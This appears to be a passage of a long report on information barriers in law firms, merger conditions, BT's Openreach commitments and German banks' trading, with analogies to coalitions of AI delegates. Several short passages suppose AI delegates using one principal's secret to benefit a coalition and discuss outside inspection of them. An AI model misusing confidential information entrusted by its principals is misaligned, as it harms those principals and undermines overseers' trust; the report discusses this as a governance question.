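The three accountants also promised not to discuss the case in the merged firm or vote at any meeting that concerned it. Under another term, the merged partnership would not be responsible for anything PKF owed as a result of the lawsuits, so the Robson Rhodes partners would not have to pay if the Names won. This removed one reason to misuse the secrets, though those partners would still be in business with people who might have to pay.

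The Names had also argued that any barrier created for the merger was "ad hoc" and therefore useless, because Lord Millett had said that an effective barrier had to be an established part of a firm's structure. Laddie read this to mean that established barriers are more likely to work than ones put up for a single problem. The crucial question, in his view, was whether the barrier would work, regardless of when the firm built it. If he had agreed with the Names, hardly any merger between firms with opposed clients could go ahead, since two firms can't have an established internal barrier between them before they merge.

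He also refused to ban social contact. The Names' proposal would have barred Attwood from meeting a Robson Rhodes partner at a Christmas party if that partner sometimes worked with someone from PKF connected to the case. Laddie thought the risk of a leak there was fanciful once the three had no professional contact with the PKF staff involved. That judgment depends on how much people talk about work when they socialise, and the same line would be harder to draw for delegates, which have no obvious equivalent of social contact.

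The case suggests that the members of a merger can keep a small, well-defined secret out of it if they can list who knows the secret, who must not learn it and when it will stop mattering. All three were fairly easy to list here. Working out whether a delegate knows a secret might be as simple as finding the files it has opened, or much harder if its operator has trained it on them. The Names kept their secrets but still lost their experts, and the same might happen to a principal whose delegate joins a coalition with an opponent.

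### Screens that later judges accepted

In *Gus Consulting GmbH v Leboeuf Lamb Greene & Macrae* (2006), the Court of Appeal considered a conflict that arose when lawyers brought a client to their new firm. LeBoeuf, an American law firm, had advised the investment bank CAIB on its Russian business in the late 1990s. In July 2005, six members of another firm moved to LeBoeuf's London office. They were in the middle of a case for a client that accused CAIB of fraud over shares in the Russian company Gazprom. They had tried to check for conflicts before moving, but LeBoeuf's system failed to identify CAIB as a former client.

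LeBoeuf put up a screen on 5 August to keep the newcomers away from CAIB's files, and in September it closed the files to all employees. It also gave the court undertakings that the newcomers would work on a different floor from the people who had advised CAIB, and that neither group would discuss the old work. Every April and October, the firm would repeat the instruction, check the screen and tell CAIB in writing that it had done so. The promise to report to CAIB goes further than the terms in the Robson Rhodes merger, where the Names could find out whether the firm was complying only by sending in an auditor.

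CAIB accepted that the newcomers would not have access to the files. It worried that an off-the-cuff remark or a raised eyebrow would give something away, since the two groups shared a small office and LeBoeuf had said that it could not practically keep them from working together. The trial judge thought that LeBoeuf had "just" succeeded in showing that the risk was theoretical. The work was seven or eight years old and involved business transactions, which lawyers tend to remember less vividly than litigation. He contrasted this with a lawyer who changes sides in the middle of a case.

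Yet the Court of Appeal had already allowed something close to that. In a ruling summarised by i-law, a partner left a firm in the middle of a long arbitration (a private alternative to a trial) and joined the firm acting for another party. She admitted that she knew relevant secrets, and she would not agree to work away from her new firm's offices. The appeal judges found no real risk that an experienced solicitor of integrity would disclose them by accident. This is hard to reconcile with Laddie's insistence on separate premises for Attwood, who was also an experienced professional. The best explanation may be that one person is easier to keep quiet than a team, but Attwood's team had only three members left.

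These rulings depend heavily on the court believing the lawyers. Lord Millett was wary of a barrier that relied on staff swearing that they knew nothing and would say nothing. In LeBoeuf's case, the court relied on sworn statements that CAIB had not challenged, and it is hard to see how it could have, because it couldn't see inside the firm. In 2022, a judge let the law firm Simmons & Simmons act against a former client, the Bank of London, and again gave considerable weight to the solicitors' own statements. CMS's *High Court refuses to restrain city firm from acting against former client*, an account by the lawyers who won the case, adds that the earlier work had earned only £5,435 and that the judge did not think the bank had identified any relevant secrets. CMS still calls such cases notoriously difficult for solicitors to win.

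Professionals sometimes break their promises to keep secrets, as a tax partner at PwC Australia did with the government's confidential plans. The judges probably thought the threat of punishment made this less likely, since anyone who breaks an undertaking to a court can face contempt proceedings. An AI delegate would not fear prison or the end of a career, so a court or coalition would need some other reason to believe its promises.

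Who bears the burden of proof may matter as much as the information barrier itself. Glencairn, which makes whisky glasses, sued two companies in separate cases for copying a design, and both companies used the same small law firm, Virtuoso Legal. While settling the first case, Virtuoso's lawyers learned confidential information about Glencairn's position. The firm put a barrier between its two teams and carried on with the second case. According to the Law Gazette, Glencairn complained that some staff from both sides of the barrier shared an office and worked together on other cases.

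Those facts resemble the ones that worried Laddie, but Glencairn lost. Legal Futures' *Court of Appeal upholds law firm’s Chinese wall* explains that Lord Millett's test applies only where the firm has owed the objector a true fiduciary duty, as it does to a client. Virtuoso had only ever acted against Glencairn, so Glencairn had to prove that the barrier did not work, and it had too little evidence. Glencairn had also revealed some of the confidential terms by going to court. The first judge accepted that small firms' barriers are more likely to be underdeveloped but thought they could still be effective.

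No court has applied this distinction to delegates, but it would affect who bears the burden of proof. A principal who confides in its own delegate resembles a client, and could reasonably expect the coalition to prove that its barrier works. A principal who reveals something while bargaining with the coalition is more like Glencairn, because it has chosen to tell an opponent. It would have to prove that the coalition had misused the information.

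A screen can't help when the person who knows the secret is also doing the new work. Sadhana Soni spent 11 months as a property company's in-house lawyer and then started her own firm. The company's former owners asked her to act for them in a possible dispute over its shares and land, but the High Court barred her from acting against her old employer, as Legal Futures' *High Court grants injunction to stop former in-house solicitor acting against ex-employer* reports. An AI tool that had read both sides' files would be in much the same position, unless its operator could keep each side's files from influencing its work for the other.

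Court cases give little idea of how often screens fail. A former client can object only after finding out that the firm has taken the new job, and KPMG had not told the prince that it had. The judges in these cases were deciding whether information might get through a screen, and none of them found that it had.

### Why current clients have to consent

All of this concerns former clients. Once the relationship ends, the firm's only continuing duty is to keep the client's secrets, according to a list of principles quoted in NIPC Law's *Confidential Information* (2006). While the relationship lasts, the firm also owes the client loyalty. Lord Millett said that a person cannot act for one client while his partner acts for another with the opposite interest, unless both clients consent. He added that this has "nothing to do with the confidentiality of client information", so even a perfect barrier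 would not remove the need for consent.

In 2004 the retailer Marks & Spencer asked a court to stop the law firm Freshfields from helping a client bid for the company, arguing that Freshfields was still acting for Marks & Spencer. The court granted the injunction, and the Court of Appeal refused Freshfields permission to appeal. Banks have more freedom in takeovers, largely because of contracts like the one between Citigroup and Toll.

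American lawyers follow stricter and more mechanical rules. The American Bar Association publishes model rules of conduct, which each state adapts. Under *Rule 1.10* (2023), if one lawyer in a firm has a conflict, nobody else in the firm may knowingly take the case either. Imputation here applies to conflicts as well as knowledge. The main exception is for a lawyer who brings a conflict from a previous firm. The new firm may act if it screens that lawyer from the case in good time, gives the lawyer no part of the fee, and meets some conditions about written notice.

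States set different limits on screens. The Indiana Courts' *Indiana Rules of Professional Conduct* allow a screen only if the incoming lawyer did not have primary responsibility for the earlier matter. According to the North Carolina State Bar's *Rule 1.10 Imputation of Conflicts of Interest*, a proper screen removes the need for the former client's consent, but a court may require more before it lets the firm stay in a lawsuit. The Illinois State Bar Association's *Rule 1.10 Imputation of Conflicts of Interest* does not let a firm use a screen to protect its current members from each other's conflicts.

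This rule would probably have changed the result for LeBoeuf. The lawyers who knew CAIB's secrets had learned them at LeBoeuf, not at a previous firm, so the exception would not have applied. English judges consider how well a particular barrier works, while the American rule depends mostly on how the conflict arose. The English approach lets more harmless work go ahead, but the American one is easier to predict and does not require a judge to guess whether someone will give a secret away. The Court of Appeal in LeBoeuf's case accepted that a flat ban on acting against former clients would be simpler and safer for them, but said that English law did not go that far. It also shared the trial judge's reservations about LeBoeuf's decision to take the case.

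The fee condition is meant to keep the screened lawyer from profiting directly from the case, although in North Carolina the lawyer can still receive a salary or partnership share agreed beforehand. This condition would be hard to copy in a coalition of delegates. If the members pursue a compromise objective, every delegate works towards the same weighted sum. The screened delegate would therefore have a stake in every matter the coalition handled, and a reason to use its secret wherever this raised the sum.

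### Firms that share a name

Some firms try to avoid imputation by never fully merging. The ABA Journal's *Dentons loses appeal to overturn $32.3M malpractice judgment; verein conflict at issue* describes how law firms use the verein, a kind of association under Swiss law, to let several partnerships share a brand but keep their finances separate. Dentons is a verein with more than 6,600 lawyers, and the journal lists Baker McKenzie, DLA Piper and Norton Rose Fulbright among other vereins. If each partnership counts as a separate firm, one of them can sue another's client.

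Dentons tested this and lost $32.3 million. The Ohio Court of Appeals' *Revolaze, L.L.C. v. Dentons US L.L.P* (2022) describes the dispute in detail. RevoLaze, a small family company in Ohio, had patented a way to use a laser to make new jeans look worn. It believed many clothing brands were using the method without paying. In February 2014 it hired Dentons US, the verein's American partnership, to bring a case at the US International Trade Commission, which can block imports that infringe a patent. An outside investor agreed to provide up to $8 million for the campaign, and Dentons US discounted and capped its fees in return for a share of the proceeds.

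One of the companies it sued was Gap, a client of Dentons Canada. Gap had 14 open matters with parts of the verein, and in March 2015 it asked the Commission's judge to disqualify Dentons US. Dentons US replied that the two partnerships were separate firms that did not share profits, could not open each other's client files, and exchanged confidential information only when working on a case together. It said this amounted to an ethical screen, and that Gap had in any case agreed to future conflicts when it hired Dentons Canada. On 7 May the judge decided that the verein was a single law firm for the purpose of the rule on current clients, and disqualified Dentons US.

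RevoLaze had to find new lawyers in the middle of the case, and they would not cap their fees. It soon owed them more than $1 million. It settled with the companies that had taken part, gave up its attempt to block all infringing imports, and ended the case in November 2015.

The U.S. International Trade Commission's *Notice of Commission Determination to Review Order No. 43* (2016) cancelled the disqualification because the case was over and the order no longer had any practical effect. The Commission expressly did not decide whether the judge had been right. To do that, it would have needed to know how the lawyers presented themselves to the public, whether they behaved as one firm, what their formal agreements said and whether they could see each other's client information. It had too little evidence, and nobody had put the verein's agreements on the record.

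RevoLaze sued Dentons US for malpractice that month. After a ten-day trial, a jury awarded RevoLaze $32,262,488.50. The Ohio Court of Appeals upheld the verdict on 28 April 2022. On 30 August the Ohio Supreme Court declined to hear the case, with two justices dissenting, according to the ABA Journal's *Dentons' $32.3M malpractice loss remains intact*.

The shared brand counted against Dentons. An expert for RevoLaze told the jury that the verein had one website listing all its lawyers, whose email addresses all ended the same way. He had also seen documents showing that the offices shared clients' confidential information around the world, which contradicted what Dentons US had told the Commission.

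The conflicts database, a shared list that lawyers search before taking a case, was probably more damaging. Dentons US had never worked for Gap, yet it had identified Gap as a conflict. The appeal judges took this as a strong sign that Dentons US did not consider itself separate enough from Dentons Canada. Mark Hogge, the partner in charge, had also left Calvin Klein out of the case because the Hong Kong office had once worked for it. He told RevoLaze's chief executive that "we don't want to draw a motion to disqualify". This made it hard to argue that the risk with Gap was unforeseeable.

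Conflict checks create a problem for any group that wants to stay partly separate. LeBoeuf got into trouble because its check missed a former client. Dentons' check worked, but it became evidence that the verein was one firm, and Dentons US went ahead without telling Gap. Giving up the check would be worse, since without it a group does not know where it needs barriers. A coalition of delegates would need a similar check, and the list of names to check would itself be sensitive, because the name of a principal's opponent can be a secret. One member might check the list for everyone, but the coalition would then have an above-the-wall function, with all the difficulties that banks have had.

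The appeal court considered only whether the jury had enough evidence about this verein, so the verdict does not prove that every verein is a single firm. Dentons maintained that the case was about whether a law firm can rely on a client's advance consent and had nothing to do with its structure. The damages depended on the jury accepting that RevoLaze would have won its import ban with its original lawyers, which Dentons disputed. But the case does show that when a barrier fails in court, the failure can harm a client whose own secrets were not at risk from the conflict. RevoLaze lost its lawyers, as the Brunei agency had lost its investigators.

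English barristers, who specialise in arguing cases in court, work in looser groups called chambers, which cause much less trouble. Members share premises, a name and clerks who manage their diaries and negotiate their fees. Each barrister is self-employed, and two members of the same chambers can appear against each other. On the Commission's list of factors, chambers look like a firm from the outside, but members do not share profits and are not supposed to see each other's papers. Secrets are most likely to leak through the clerks, because they deal with both sides.

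Delegates could copy this by sharing tools, a reputation and some administrative help while each kept its own files and goals. Such a coalition would be easier to trust than a verein whose offices share client information. But it would give up much of what Dai hoped to gain from merging, since its members would still have to bargain with each other.

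## How do merger conditions and data rules keep information apart in a combined company?

Banks and professional firms use information barriers to protect their clients, but a competition authority may want one to protect a company's rivals when it buys a business they depend on. For example, if an airline bought the firm that ran other airlines' booking systems, it could see which of their new routes were selling well and copy them. The other airlines might then stop trying new routes.

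An authority can try to block such a merger or require the company to sell the part that causes the problem. It can also allow the merger on condition that the company keeps certain information apart, using a barrier that competition lawyers usually call a firewall. A firewall preserves any benefits the merger has for customers, but someone has to supervise it for years.

Merger conditions normally specify which information is protected, where the company must store it and which employees may see it. They often require an outside monitoring trustee to check that the company complies. They usually have an end date because markets change, although some secrets may stay valuable for longer.

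### A health insurer with its rivals' claims

In January 2021, UnitedHealth Group agreed to buy Change Healthcare for about $13 billion. UnitedHealth owns the largest commercial health insurer in the United States and Optum, which sells software and services to other insurers. Change ran the country's largest clearinghouse for medical claims, an electronic exchange that carries doctors' bills to insurers and returns the insurers' responses. Just over half of all commercial medical claims passed through it, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2022).

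Before an insurer processes these claims, they can show which employers have the healthiest staff, and so which ones a competitor might want to win over. Afterwards, they can also show the discounts the insurer has agreed with doctors and the rules it uses to refuse payment. Change had the right to use about half of the data it carried for purposes other than passing it on. That half was about a quarter of all commercial claims data. For many of UnitedHealth's main rivals, its rights covered a smaller share of their claims data, between 12% and 21%.

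In February 2022, the US government, New York and Minnesota sued to stop UnitedHealth from buying Change Healthcare. In May, UnitedHealth issued an information-barrier policy for the merged business. Staff could not disclose a customer's sensitive information to any UnitedHealth unit that competed with that customer, or use it for that unit's benefit. They could open the information only if their job required it, and the company would store it where the competing units had no access. UnitedHealth had had a more general policy of this kind since 2007. It also agreed to sell ClaimsXten, Change's claims-checking software, to a private-equity firm.

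The government argued that Optum would gain more of the rivals' data, with rights to use it, and would have a reason to share the data, or lessons drawn from it, with its sister insurer. It said the rivals would expect this and innovate less, because UnitedHealth could copy their ideas, and that competition would suffer as a result.

The government did not think the barrier would stop UnitedHealth from misusing its customers' data. A company with several divisions tries to maximise its total profit, so UnitedHealth might sacrifice some of Optum's business if its insurer gained more. UnitedHealth had also written the barrier policy itself and could repeal it. Gautam Gowrisankaran, an economist who testified for the government, thought misuse would cost UnitedHealth very little because its customers would never find out.

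Judge Carl Nichols ruled for UnitedHealth in September. He was willing to assume the first step, but noted that Optum already received much of the same kind of data from rival insurers and that the government's experts had not measured how much would be new. On the second step, he accepted that UnitedHealth would have some incentive to misuse the data but found that it had a stronger incentive to protect it. Outside customers had brought Optum about $63 billion in revenue the year before. Executives testified that losing customers' trust would put all of this revenue at risk, because customers thought of Optum as a single unit. Optum's contracts also required it to protect customers' data and typically let them audit its protections.

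The judge thought it speculative that UnitedHealth would abandon its policy and found no evidence that anyone had ever breached it. The third step failed because employees of rival insurers testified that they would keep innovating. Even if they innovated less, the government had not shown that competition would fall substantially.

The judge's reasoning seems weakest on whether misuse would be detected. UnitedHealth would lose customers for misusing their data only if they found out about it. If, to use invented figures, misuse would earn the company $1 billion and discovery would cost it $20 billion, misuse would pay whenever the chance of discovery was below 5%. The judge called Gowrisankaran's point speculation, but much of the evidence against it came from executives who said they knew of no breach. They could have said that truthfully even if leaks had gone unnoticed. But Optum had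 held rivals' data for years, and the government, which investigated for more than a year before suing, produced no example of misuse.

The burden of proof also mattered. KPMG had to satisfy the House of Lords that there was no real risk of a leak, whereas here the government had to prove that misuse was likely. UnitedHealth might well have lost under the test KPMG faced. The judge relied on the barrier but did not order UnitedHealth to keep it or appoint anyone to inspect it, so it remained the company's own policy.

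UnitedHealth's employees were one safeguard in the case. The judge asked Peter Dumont, the company's chief privacy officer, what would happen if employees were told to share the data, and he replied that "you would see a lot of people quitting". Resignations on that scale would be hard to hide. A coalition of delegates would have a similar safeguard only if its delegates refused such orders and someone outside the coalition could find out about the refusals.

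### How authorities judge these conditions

In 2017, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a study of 89 merger orders it had issued between 2006 and 2012. It examined 50 of them closely, partly by interviewing companies in the affected markets. Only four of these 50 concerned vertical mergers, in which a company combines with a supplier or a customer, as UnitedHealth did with Change. Orders for vertical mergers often restrict how the company behaves, for instance by making it keep a rival's information away from its own sales staff. The FTC judged all four orders successful.

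That is encouraging, but four is a small number, and the FTC counted an order as a success if competition held up. Competition could survive a few leaks or suffer for reasons unrelated to information, so the study provides little evidence of how well the barriers worked.

Authorities still disagree about conditions on conduct, which include information barriers. In May 2025 Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said in a statement on a software merger that he preferred companies to sell businesses and was wary of conditions that an authority has to keep policing. That same year, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority proposed guidance that would make it more open to such conditions. The disagreement seems to depend partly on how much supervision an authority is prepared to do. An agency with few engineers and many old orders to monitor has good reason to prefer a sale, because it needs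 to check a sale only once.

### Google's silo for health data

When Google sought to buy Fitbit, which makes wristbands that record exercise and heart rate, the European Commission reviewed the deal. It worried that Google, already very strong in online advertising, could use Fitbit users' health data to aim advertisements more precisely than its competitors could. The barrier therefore had to separate the health data from the data Google used for advertising, even though Google would own both.

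The European Commission (2020) approved Google's purchase of Fitbit on conditions that Google had offered. Google may not use health and wellness data from Fitbit or other wrist-worn devices for its advertising business. The ban covers what the sensors record, including location, and anything users type in themselves. It applies only to users in the European Economic Area, which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Google must keep the relevant Fitbit data in a "data silo", separate from any data it uses for advertising.

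Users can choose whether other Google services may use the health data in the silo, according to EU Reporter. The barrier therefore depends partly on purpose, so with a user's permission, a Google fitness app could use a heart-rate record that Google's advertising system could not. This is harder to enforce than a complete block on access, because someone has to track what happens to the data after a permitted service opens it. Delegates would often need barriers of this kind. For example, an agent might need to know its principal's salary to fill in a tax return, but should not use it when negotiating on behalf of the coalition.

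The conditions last for ten years, and the Commission can extend the advertising condition by up to ten more. A trustee monitors Google's compliance and has access to the company's records, staff, facilities and technical information. The trustee may also share its reports with Ireland's data protection regulator. The European Commission's *Monitoring Trustee in Case M.9660* (2021) names the trustee as the London branch of the Dutch bank ING, which third parties can contact with questions. Banks don't usually inspect computer storage, so the monitoring must depend heavily on the technical help ING gets. The trustee reports to the Commission, so Fitbit's users have little way to judge the silo for themselves.

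### A limit that does not depend on a merger

The EU has since imposed a broader limit on the largest technology platforms, whether or not they buy other companies. Under article 5(2) of the Digital Markets Act, a company the Commission has designated as a "gatekeeper" may not combine personal data from one of its main services with data from its other services or from outside companies. It also may not use personal data from a main service in services it provides separately, or the reverse. The company can do either if it gives users a specific choice and they consent.

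In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, €200 million for breaking this rule. Between March and November 2024, Meta had made European users choose between letting it combine their data for personalised advertising and paying for an ad-free version. The Commission decided that this choice did not meet the law's requirements because users could not get an equivalent service that used less of their data. In December 2025 the Commission announced that Meta would offer users a new choice from January 2026, including an option with less personalised advertising.

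Under this rule, the data stay apart unless the person they describe agrees to combine them. A similar rule might suit delegates, whose principals could decide what to share with a coalition. But if the coalition told principals to disclose everything or leave, they would face much the same choice that Meta gave its users. Their consent would be more meaningful if they could keep some information private and still get most of the benefits of joining.

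### BT's record of its own breaches

The most useful published record of breaches comes from BT, Britain's former telephone monopoly, which was already a combined company. BT owns Openreach, which runs the lines that many competing broadband companies rent. BT's own retail businesses are also Openreach customers, and they would have an unfair advantage if they could see Openreach's plans or its other customers' orders.

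In September 2005 BT gave undertakings to Ofcom, the communications regulator, to run Openreach separately and treat its customers equally. The Equality of Access Board, made up of three independent members, a BT executive and a non-executive BT director as chair, monitored compliance. According to the board's *Response to Ofcom's Digital Communications Review Consultation*, BT committed 119 breaches in the ten years to July 2015, 14 of which were missed deadlines. The board classed 59 breaches as non-trivial and 60 as trivial, meaning among other things that they had little or no effect on other providers. By 2015, the most common causes were computer problems and people sharing information they should not have.

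Ofcom's *Monitoring of compliance with the new governance arrangements relating to Openreach* (2017) describes a stricter arrangement that BT offered that year, which made Openreach a distinct company with its own staff and management. BT still owns Openreach and has to approve some of its larger decisions, so some information must pass between them. Anyone at BT who receives Openreach's commercial information, or confidential information about its customers, needs a marker linked to their job. Standing agreements cover routine sharing. Staff must record each disclosure of significant information.

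A committee made up mainly of BT's non-executive directors decided whether BT had breached these commitments. It called a breach serious if it could well have caused harm, and trivial if it was unlikely to have harmed another provider. BT's audit committee took over the job in April 2024. The counts below come from the BT Compliance Committee's *Annual Review 2018/19* (2019), *Annual Review 2020/21* (2021) and *BTCC Annual Review 2021/23* and, for the last two years, from reviews by BT (2024, 2025). They omit 2019/20, a year in which the committee later said cases were few and mostly trivial.

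| Period | Serious breaches | Trivial breaches | How many concerned information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018/19 | 0 | 6 | 5 or 6 |
| July 2020 to June 2021 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| July 2021 to early April 2023 | 2 | 2 | 1 to 3 |
| April 2023 to March 2024 | 1 | 2 | 0 to 2 |
| April 2024 to March 2025 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 4 | 18 | 15 to 20 |

The last column gives ranges because the reviews do not describe every trivial breach. BT's directors judged four of the 22 breaches (18%) serious, and at least two-thirds of the 22 concerned information. The table leaves out cases where staff broke BT's internal procedures without breaching the commitments. In 2018/19, for instance, seven such cases involved people who were entitled to see the information but did not have the right marker.

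Two of the serious breaches involved information. Early in the pandemic, a new feature in Microsoft Teams, the video-meeting software, gave BT staff access to recordings of some Openreach meetings. Investigators found that one person without a marker had watched a recording containing protected information. In the last three months of 2022, someone sent an investment paper to people in BT's retail units without removing Openreach's commercial information. The other two involved equipment and systems. In one, BT engineers had installed their own cables when they should have used an Openreach product, a mistake BT had already made in 2008 and 2017.

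The three trivial breaches of 2024/25 all involved emails sent to the wrong people. One director sent senior colleagues the financial effects of some proposed Openreach changes, then immediately recalled the message. Another sent BT's executive committee a summary of a security incident that listed how many customers of other providers had lost service. The recipients included the heads of BT's consumer and business units. In the third case, an economics director copied a BT Business manager on a document clearly marked restricted.

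These are ordinary office mistakes, but AI agents could make some of them too, such as sending a file to the wrong recipient or keeping access they needed only for an earlier task. Ofcom's *2023 Openreach Monitoring Report* (2023) links occasional breaches to changes of staff and new computer systems, and a coalition that often added members and tools would frequently go through similar changes. BT's *Commitments Bulletin No 30* already records a trivial confidentiality breach in June 2025 involving AI tools used for Openreach tasks.

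### Why the log does not give a failure rate

Calculating a failure rate requires both the number of leaks and the number of opportunities for a leak. BT's log includes only breaches that someone noticed and reported, and it covers only BT's side because Openreach has its own committee. Ofcom's *Openreach Monitoring Report* lists two trivial breaches on Openreach's side in the year before September 2024, both involving customers' confidential information.

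The number of opportunities for a breach is even harder to find. In 2015 the undertakings applied to about 73,000 BT employees. If that number had held throughout the decade, 119 breaches would be about one for every 6,000 employee-years. But many of those employees probably never handled Openreach's protected information, and some of the breaches did not involve information. A better denominator would be the number of messages or files that could have carried protected information to the wrong person, but the reviews do not include it.

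Rivals' complaints can't be relied on to expose breaches, because rivals see so little of what happens inside the company. The Equality of Access Board acknowledged that evidence of a breach often emerged only after a detailed search of BT's systems, so it let other providers raise concerns without proof. They did so 214 times in ten years, and eight of the resulting investigations found a breach. They made only six formal complaints in the same period, and the board upheld one.

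Providers can't complain about leaks they don't know about, so BT claimed too much in 2025 when it wrote that the continued absence of formal complaints showed that its processes were effective and its stakeholders satisfied. BT also reported that breaches and procedural failures had generally declined since 2018. Its staff may have become more careful as they got used to the rules, and Ofcom's *The Openreach Monitoring Unit* describes the commitments as well embedded in 2025. But the decline could also mean that people had become less likely to report problems.

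The compliance committee was more cautious about its own figures. In 2021 it wrote that the breaches "tell us little" about whether BT's people had taken the commitments to heart, and it spent more of its meetings talking to Openreach, Ofcom and other providers. The log is probably best treated as a minimum count of accidents. Someone who leaked a secret on purpose would have no reason to report it, so the absence of deliberate leaks from the log is only weak evidence that none happened. The log is more useful for learning how accidents happen, and BT has used it to improve its training and controls.

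### What an outside inspector adds

A bank that designs its own barrier decides how strict to make it, as long as it meets legal requirements. Merger conditions and regulatory commitments give an outsider more say. The Commission could have refused Google's terms, and the trustee can question Google's engineers. BT's arrangement is less independent because its own directors judge the breaches, but they report them to Ofcom and publish them. UnitedHealth's barrier is closest to a voluntary one, although its customers can check it to some extent through their audit rights.

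Even with an inspector in place, a merged company would still gain from a leak. UnitedHealth's insurer would profit from knowing its rivals' payment rules, and BT's retail units would profit from seeing Openreach's plans. A merged agent with a compromise objective would have a similar incentive whenever one principal's secret could help the rest of the coalition. This is an inference from the companies' incentives, since none of these cases involved such an agent. It suggests that principals should want someone outside the coalition to set the terms of its information barriers and inspect them.

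Penalties are harder to get right, because a large one gives a company a reason both to prevent leaks and to hide those it fails to prevent. The judge in UnitedHealth's case trusted the barrier largely because a leak could harm the company so much. But the Equality of Access Board, which had learned of more than half of BT's breaches from BT itself, warned that penalising every breach, however minor, might reduce self-reporting. It suggested limiting the scope of any penalties. Coalitions could likewise treat accidents leniently when a delegate reports them promptly, and save heavy penalties for deliberate leaks and for breaches that an inspector finds first.

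## How often does information cross the barriers inside banks?

Unlike BT's log of breaches, supervisors' records of trades can reveal leaks that nobody reported, because people can profit from a secret about a company by trading its shares. If a bank's barrier works, its traders should do no better with the shares of the bank's clients than with other shares. Researchers therefore test whether these traders act as if they had inside information.

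The same pattern can appear without a leak. Some traders are skilled. A bank that understands the chemical industry may lend to chemical companies and also trade their shares well, without its loan officers and traders speaking to each other. Public news can also prompt two parts of a bank to act on the same day. A study of leaks is convincing only if it rules out these explanations.

Two recent studies address this question unusually well, and they seem to disagree. German banks appear to have traded on what their borrowers told them, but in the market for the Israeli shekel, information appears to have stayed behind the barriers. A 2026 revision of the shekel study has narrowed the disagreement considerably.

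### German banks and their borrowers

Companies tell their banks things that investors don't know. German law requires a bank to obtain financial information before it makes a loan, and loan contracts commonly require borrowers to report important changes in their business. A company planning a takeover may have to tell its bank early to get financing.

Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber (2023) asked in *Know Your Customer* whether this information reaches the bank's traders. The July 2026 version combines the German central bank's loan register with the market supervisor's trade records, which nobody had linked for supervision before. It covers 47 banks, 618 listed companies and about 168 million trades worth €3.5 trillion from 2012 to 2017. It counts a bank as a company's main lender if the bank is the largest lender or provides at least a quarter of the company's loans. Five banks account for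 83% of these relationships, but leaving out any single bank does not change the results.

The banks' trades in their borrowers' shares earned about 4.5% to 6.1% a year more than their trades in other shares. Expertise could explain that, so the researchers examined 39,994 corporate events, such as profit announcements, takeovers and changes to dividends. For each event, they calculated each bank's net purchases of the company's shares in the two weeks before. They compared different banks before the same event to control for anything that every trader could foresee. They also compared the same bank's trades in borrowers and non-borrowers from the same industry to control for its general knowledge of that industry.

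The most useful events are the unscheduled ones, such as profit warnings and special dividends. A good analyst can prepare for scheduled results but can rarely predict the date of a profit warning. Yet the main lenders' advantage was larger before unscheduled events. It appeared only when the share price then moved by more than 2% relative to the market. The lenders built their positions in the two weeks before the news and reversed them within the following month. They also bought more before good takeover news, especially when the borrower was selling a business.

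The quantities were small. Before these larger surprises, the gap between the lenders' extra buying ahead of good news and their extra selling ahead of bad news was about 0.003% of the company's shares, or roughly €68,000 of shares for an average-sized company in the sample. These trading figures are averages that include all the cases where the bank did not trade.

Haselmann and colleagues call it a suspicious trade when a bank buys before good news and then sells, or sells before bad news and then buys. A trader who tossed a coin before and after each event to decide whether to buy or sell would do this 25% of the time. Across all events, the banks that traded did it 25.7% of the time, barely above chance. Around unscheduled events with price moves above 2%, the rate was 25.8% for banks that were not main lenders and 6.2 percentage points higher, or about 32%, for main lenders.

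So about two-thirds of the main lenders' trades around these surprises did not fit the pattern. The size of the increase is also uncertain, with a 95% range of roughly 2 to 10 points. But the advantage added 0.73 percentage points to the return on each event, and main lenders' trades brought in about 14% of the banks' profits from trading around events, although they made up only 1.6% of the cases.

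The researchers also calculated the banks' profits from all their trading in these shares, using data on 33 banks from 2014 to 2017. Being the main lender was worth about €400,000 extra per company per quarter. Main lenders had 11 such borrowers at a time on average, which would bring each bank's extra profit to about €4.4 million a quarter. A stricter comparison, between times when a bank was a company's main lender and times when it was not, doubles the estimate to about €800,000 per company, but that estimate is not statistically different from zero by the usual standard. The banks lost a little money on average in the shares of other companies.

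### Could the traders just be good at their jobs?

Haselmann and colleagues compared the same bank's trading in the same company's shares over time. They found an advantage while the bank was the company's main lender, but no significant advantage before the relationship began or after it ended. This pattern is hard to explain by expertise, which takes time to build and should not vanish when a loan ends.

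The advantage also grew when the bank had recently learned more about the borrower, as banks do before they grant a new loan. For the same bank and borrower, the extra buying before good news was about three times as large in the quarter after a large new loan as in other quarters. When the definition of a new loan was loosened to include increases of as little as €2 million, the difference was too small to be clear.

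Events that involve two companies, mostly mergers, are the most telling test. A bank that lends to a company planning to buy another could learn about the deal from its borrower, even if it has no lending relationship with the target. Around such joint events, the bank was about 20 percentage points more likely to make a suspicious trade in the other company's shares. The same banks had no advantage around that company's other events, although a better understanding of the company should have helped them then too. This test uses only 742 observations, compared with more than 13,000 in the main test, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

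Private information from the lending side seems a much more likely explanation for the banks' trading results than an innocent one, such as better public analysis, though that may account for some of the evidence. If a bank's analysts covered a company only while it was a client, the bank's traders would have better public analysis for exactly as long as the loan lasted. But this would not easily explain why the banks did so well in the shares of their borrowers' merger partners, and only around events that the two companies shared.

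### How a trading limit can carry a secret

A loan officer could directly tell a trader what a borrower has said. Haselmann and colleagues also examine a less direct route, through risk management, which is an above-the-wall function. A bank that lends to a company and also holds its shares could lose on both at once, so international banking rules require a central unit to monitor risk across the whole bank. In German banks, this unit considers the lending side's ratings of borrowers when setting limits that also apply to traders.

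Suppose the traders have shorted a borrower's shares, betting that the price will fall, and the lending side hears that the company is about to announce a lucrative deal. The risk managers are not allowed to tell the traders about it. But if they lower the limit on the bet to protect the bank, the traders may guess that good news is coming. Darwell's order to stop buying Patrick shares raised the same problem at Citigroup, but that was a single order, whereas risk managers set limits routinely.

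The researchers could not see the limits, so they looked at the positions banks held 15 days before an event. Relative to other banks, main lenders with a short position in the borrower bought about five times as much before good news as main lenders that already owned its shares. Before bad news, main lenders that owned the shares sold some, while the others did no significant trading. Banks therefore tended to get out of positions that were about to lose money.

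We would expect this if risk managers acted on secrets from the lending side, but the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't prove they did. A trader who had heard the news from a colleague would also want to close a losing bet first. And tighter limits can't explain why main lenders that already owned a borrower's shares bought more of them before good news, since a tighter limit gives a trader no reason to make a bet larger.

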